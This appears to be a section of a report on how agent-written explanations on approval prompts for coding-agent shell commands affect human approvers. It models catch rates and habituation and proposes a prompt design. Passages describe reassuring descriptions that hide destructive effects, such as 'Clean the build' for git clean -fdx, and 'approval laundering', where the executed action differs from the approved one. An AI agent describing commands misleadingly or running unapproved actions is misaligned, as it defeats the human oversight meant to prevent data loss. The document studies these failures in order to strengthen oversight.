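
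*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Whether they relied on bad advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn by getting the answer right. Explanations reduced overreliance most when the maze was difficult to solve unaided but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

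This resolves much of the conflict. People weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit, rather than mechanically trusting or rejecting an explanation. An explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. A route through a maze does this because anyone can trace it with a finger, but an argument for why a review is positive doesn't make the review much quicker to judge.

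The same reasoning applies to commands. For an approver who wants to save time, a check is worthwhile if:

time to check < chance that the command does damage × time lost if it does

Suppose an approver believes that one unfamiliar command in 200 will do damage that takes two hours to repair. The expected repair time is then 120 minutes ÷ 200, or 36 seconds per command. The agent proposes `git clean -fdx`. Looking up the three options in the manual would take two minutes, so the approver doesn't bother.

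Now suppose the prompt includes the line "Deletes every file Git isn't tracking, including ignored ones such as .env". Checking whether `.env` holds anything important takes ten seconds, well under 36, so the approver looks and finds the passwords.

The description "Clean the build", by contrast, discourages checking. It makes the command no quicker to check, and it sounds so routine that the approver may put the chance of damage at one in 2,000. The right-hand side then drops to 3.6 seconds, so even a ten-second check seems like a waste of time. The numbers are invented, and people rarely do this calculation, but the example shows how one explanation can lead an approver to check while another persuades the same approver not to.

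An explanation that speeds up an approver's check doesn't necessarily improve it. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built displays that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also gave them false confidence. An approver who has confirmed one claim in an explanation may feel they have checked the command.

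### Understanding a prompt, and seeing it too often

Permission requests were hard to understand long before coding agents existed. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the list of permissions that phones used to show before installing an app. In the more recent agent experiment, 80 volunteers answered 57 percent of the comprehension questions correctly when they saw only a short description, and 82 percent when they also saw the consequence statement.

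Those volunteers made 12 decisions each, while a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. Attention to a repeated signal tends to fade (*habituation*). In a field experiment on consent dialogs (2010), Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted a dialog more readily the more it looked like the boilerplate they were used to.

Anthropic's testers showed the same sort of decline within a single session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because those who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been careless from the start. Wu and colleagues still list the link between the number of prompts and how careful people are as a hypothesis for future studies.

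Approvers can get used to explanations in the same way. In Claude Code, every agent-written description is a few words long and appears in the same place, so "Delete all untracked files" looks just like the fifty descriptions of harmless commands before it. An approver who has learned that the descriptions never contain anything important will stop reading them, and their accuracy will then make no difference to what the approver decides.

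Changing a warning's appearance can reduce habituation, as Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found when they scanned the brains of people viewing security warnings repeatedly. This suggests giving approval prompts for destructive commands a distinct look and using it for nothing else, since it will become as familiar as the rest if routine commands get it too.

Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox and ask to rerun them outside it if they fail. Zhong and colleagues write that frequent requests of this kind push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. Better explanations might help people answer each request, but they would not reduce the number of requests.

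### How often does an explanation have to warn?

Good explanations should help approvers catch destructive commands, while reassuring ones should make them miss more. Whether explanations help overall depends on how often each effect occurs. A simple model can show this trade-off, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured them for shell commands.

Suppose approvers catch 50 percent of destructive commands when they have only the command to go on. They catch 90 percent if the explanation warns of the loss and 20 percent if it reassures them. If the explanation warns in a share *q* of destructive cases and reassures in the rest, approvers catch:

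0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

This is higher than 0.5 when *q* is more than 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43 percent. Each warning adds 40 percentage points to the chance of catching a command, and each false reassurance subtracts 30, so explanations raise the overall chance when there are more than three warnings for every four false reassurances.

That is a low standard. No one knows how often explanations fail to warn, but it would be surprising if a current model missed the loss in over half of destructive commands. For an approver like this one, explanations probably do more good than harm.

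Although explanations help on average, they make approvers more likely to miss a destructive command when the explanation is wrongly reassuring. Suppose an explainer warns of the loss in 90 of 100 destructive commands. Approvers now catch 83 of the 100, up from 50 without explanations. But of the ten commands without a warning, eight get through, compared with about five if there were no explanations. Approvers are more likely to trust an explainer with a better record, so the 20 percent catch rate for commands without a warning could fall further as the explainer improves.

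#### Different approvers, different break-even points

The break-even share depends on how well approvers do by themselves and how they react. In general, it is:

(catch rate unaided − catch rate when reassured) ÷ (catch rate when warned − catch rate when reassured)

| Approver | Unaided | When warned | When reassured | Explanations must warn in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 90% | 20% | 43% of cases |
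| Careful expert who trusts explanations | 80% | 90% | 20% | 86% |
| Inattentive approver | 14% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| Approver tired of false alarms | 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

The inattentive approver's unaided rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers. A bad explanation does little harm to someone who already misses most dangerous commands, and a good one can help them a lot if they notice the warning. The 90 percent figure may be too optimistic for them.

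Careful experts, by contrast, can catch most destructive commands by reading them, so an explainer has to be very good before it helps them. It will do harm if they stop reading the commands because the explanations are usually right. The risk is much smaller for experts who use the explanation only as a second check, because a reassuring explanation would hardly reduce the share of destructive commands they catch.

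False alarms lower the figure in the "When warned" column because approvers stop taking warnings seriously. If that figure falls from 90 to 60 percent, the break-even share rises from 43 to 75 percent. Warning more often can therefore make an explainer less useful.

#### It matters which commands get the warning

The model uses the same catch rates for all destructive commands, but some are much easier to spot than others. Suppose half of them are obvious, like `rm -rf reports`, and approvers catch 80 percent of those unaided. The other half are obscure, like `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/`, and approvers catch 20 percent. The average is still 50 percent. Suppose also that a warning raises the catch rate to 90 percent for both kinds, while a reassurance cuts it to two fifths of the unaided rate, the same proportional drop as from 50 to 20 percent.

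An explainer that warns about the obvious half of the commands and reassures about the obscure half raises the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent for commands like `rm -rf reports`, but lowers it from 20 to 8 percent for commands like the `rsync` one. The average falls from 50 percent with no explanations to 49 percent, even though the explainer warns in half of all cases, which is above the 43 percent break-even share.

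If warnings appear only on the obscure half of the commands, approvers catch 32 percent of the obvious commands and 90 percent of the obscure ones, an average of 61 percent. The number of warnings is the same, but they are now on the commands where approvers need them.

A real explainer seems more likely to resemble the first of these two, because both models and people can tell from the word `rm` that something will be deleted. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help should therefore test them on the commands that approvers miss unaided, since a high score on commands that everybody recognises wouldn't answer that question.

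### What to put on the prompt

We have little direct evidence about which format is best. The experiment with the consequence statement changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered, but its design is a reasonable starting point. The prompt quotes the user's original instructions, then gives the exact action. A sentence directly above the buttons describes the combined effect and links to the recorded events that support it. The sentence doesn't label the action safe or unsafe, so the approver makes that judgement.

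For a shell command, a prompt along those lines might read:

```
You asked:  Fix the build
Command:    git clean -fdx
Deletes:    212 files, including .env (not saved in Git)
Purpose:    Remove old compiled files
```

Putting the effect before the purpose makes sense, though nobody seems to have tested the order. A hurried approver may read only one line, and they would learn what they could lose from the line above, but only the agent's aim from "Remove old compiled files". The request at the top lets them judge whether the loss is in proportion to the task.

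The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted to know whether an action could be undone, which the note about Git covers but few agent-written descriptions have room for. A developer in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". For most commands, only a trial run could show this, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether a preview would improve decisions or merely make people more confident.

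#### Keeping the command visible

Showing a friendly description instead of the command would make a prompt less intimidating, but it would remove the only line that is certain to be true. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0 to 43.3 percent when the short description was accompanied by the exact details of the action, and legitimate approvals barely changed. Each prompt had only 20 users, so the difference could be chance. The details were also recipients and file names, which are easier to read than command-line options.

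The exact command should also stay on the screen so that an approval covers only that command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs isn't the one the user approved. It proposes tying each approval to the precise action on the prompt and asking again if any detail changes. If the prompt showed only "Clean the build" instead of `git clean -fdx`, the approval could cover almost anything.

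#### Always shown, or only on request?

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports showing explanations only on request. Participants who had to request the AI's advice had a chance to form their own opinion first, and they relied less on bad advice. An approval prompt could similarly show the command alone and reveal the explanation when the approver presses a key.

But those participants knew that every meal presented a problem to solve, whereas an approver who doesn't suspect a command has little reason to press the key. Someone who can't read shell commands also can't form their own opinion of one, so hiding the explanation would remove what little information they have.

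Showing everything every time slows approvers down. In the study of the four prompts, a typical decision took 17 seconds longer with the consequence statement and its evidence than with the short description. At 100 prompts a day, that adds up to about 28 minutes, and hardly anyone would spend that time on commands like `npm test`.

A compromise would be to show one line about the command's effect in every prompt and give the full explanation only to approvers who ask for it. The program could show the full explanation automatically when it detects that a command will delete or overwrite something. Approvers would then do most of their reading on the commands most likely to cause losses, but this relies on the program to recognise those commands, and approvers might come to assume that a command is safe whenever the full explanation stays hidden.

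Slowing people down also has a limit, because Claude Code's users can turn the prompts off if they dislike them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had to use the designs they disliked until the study ended.
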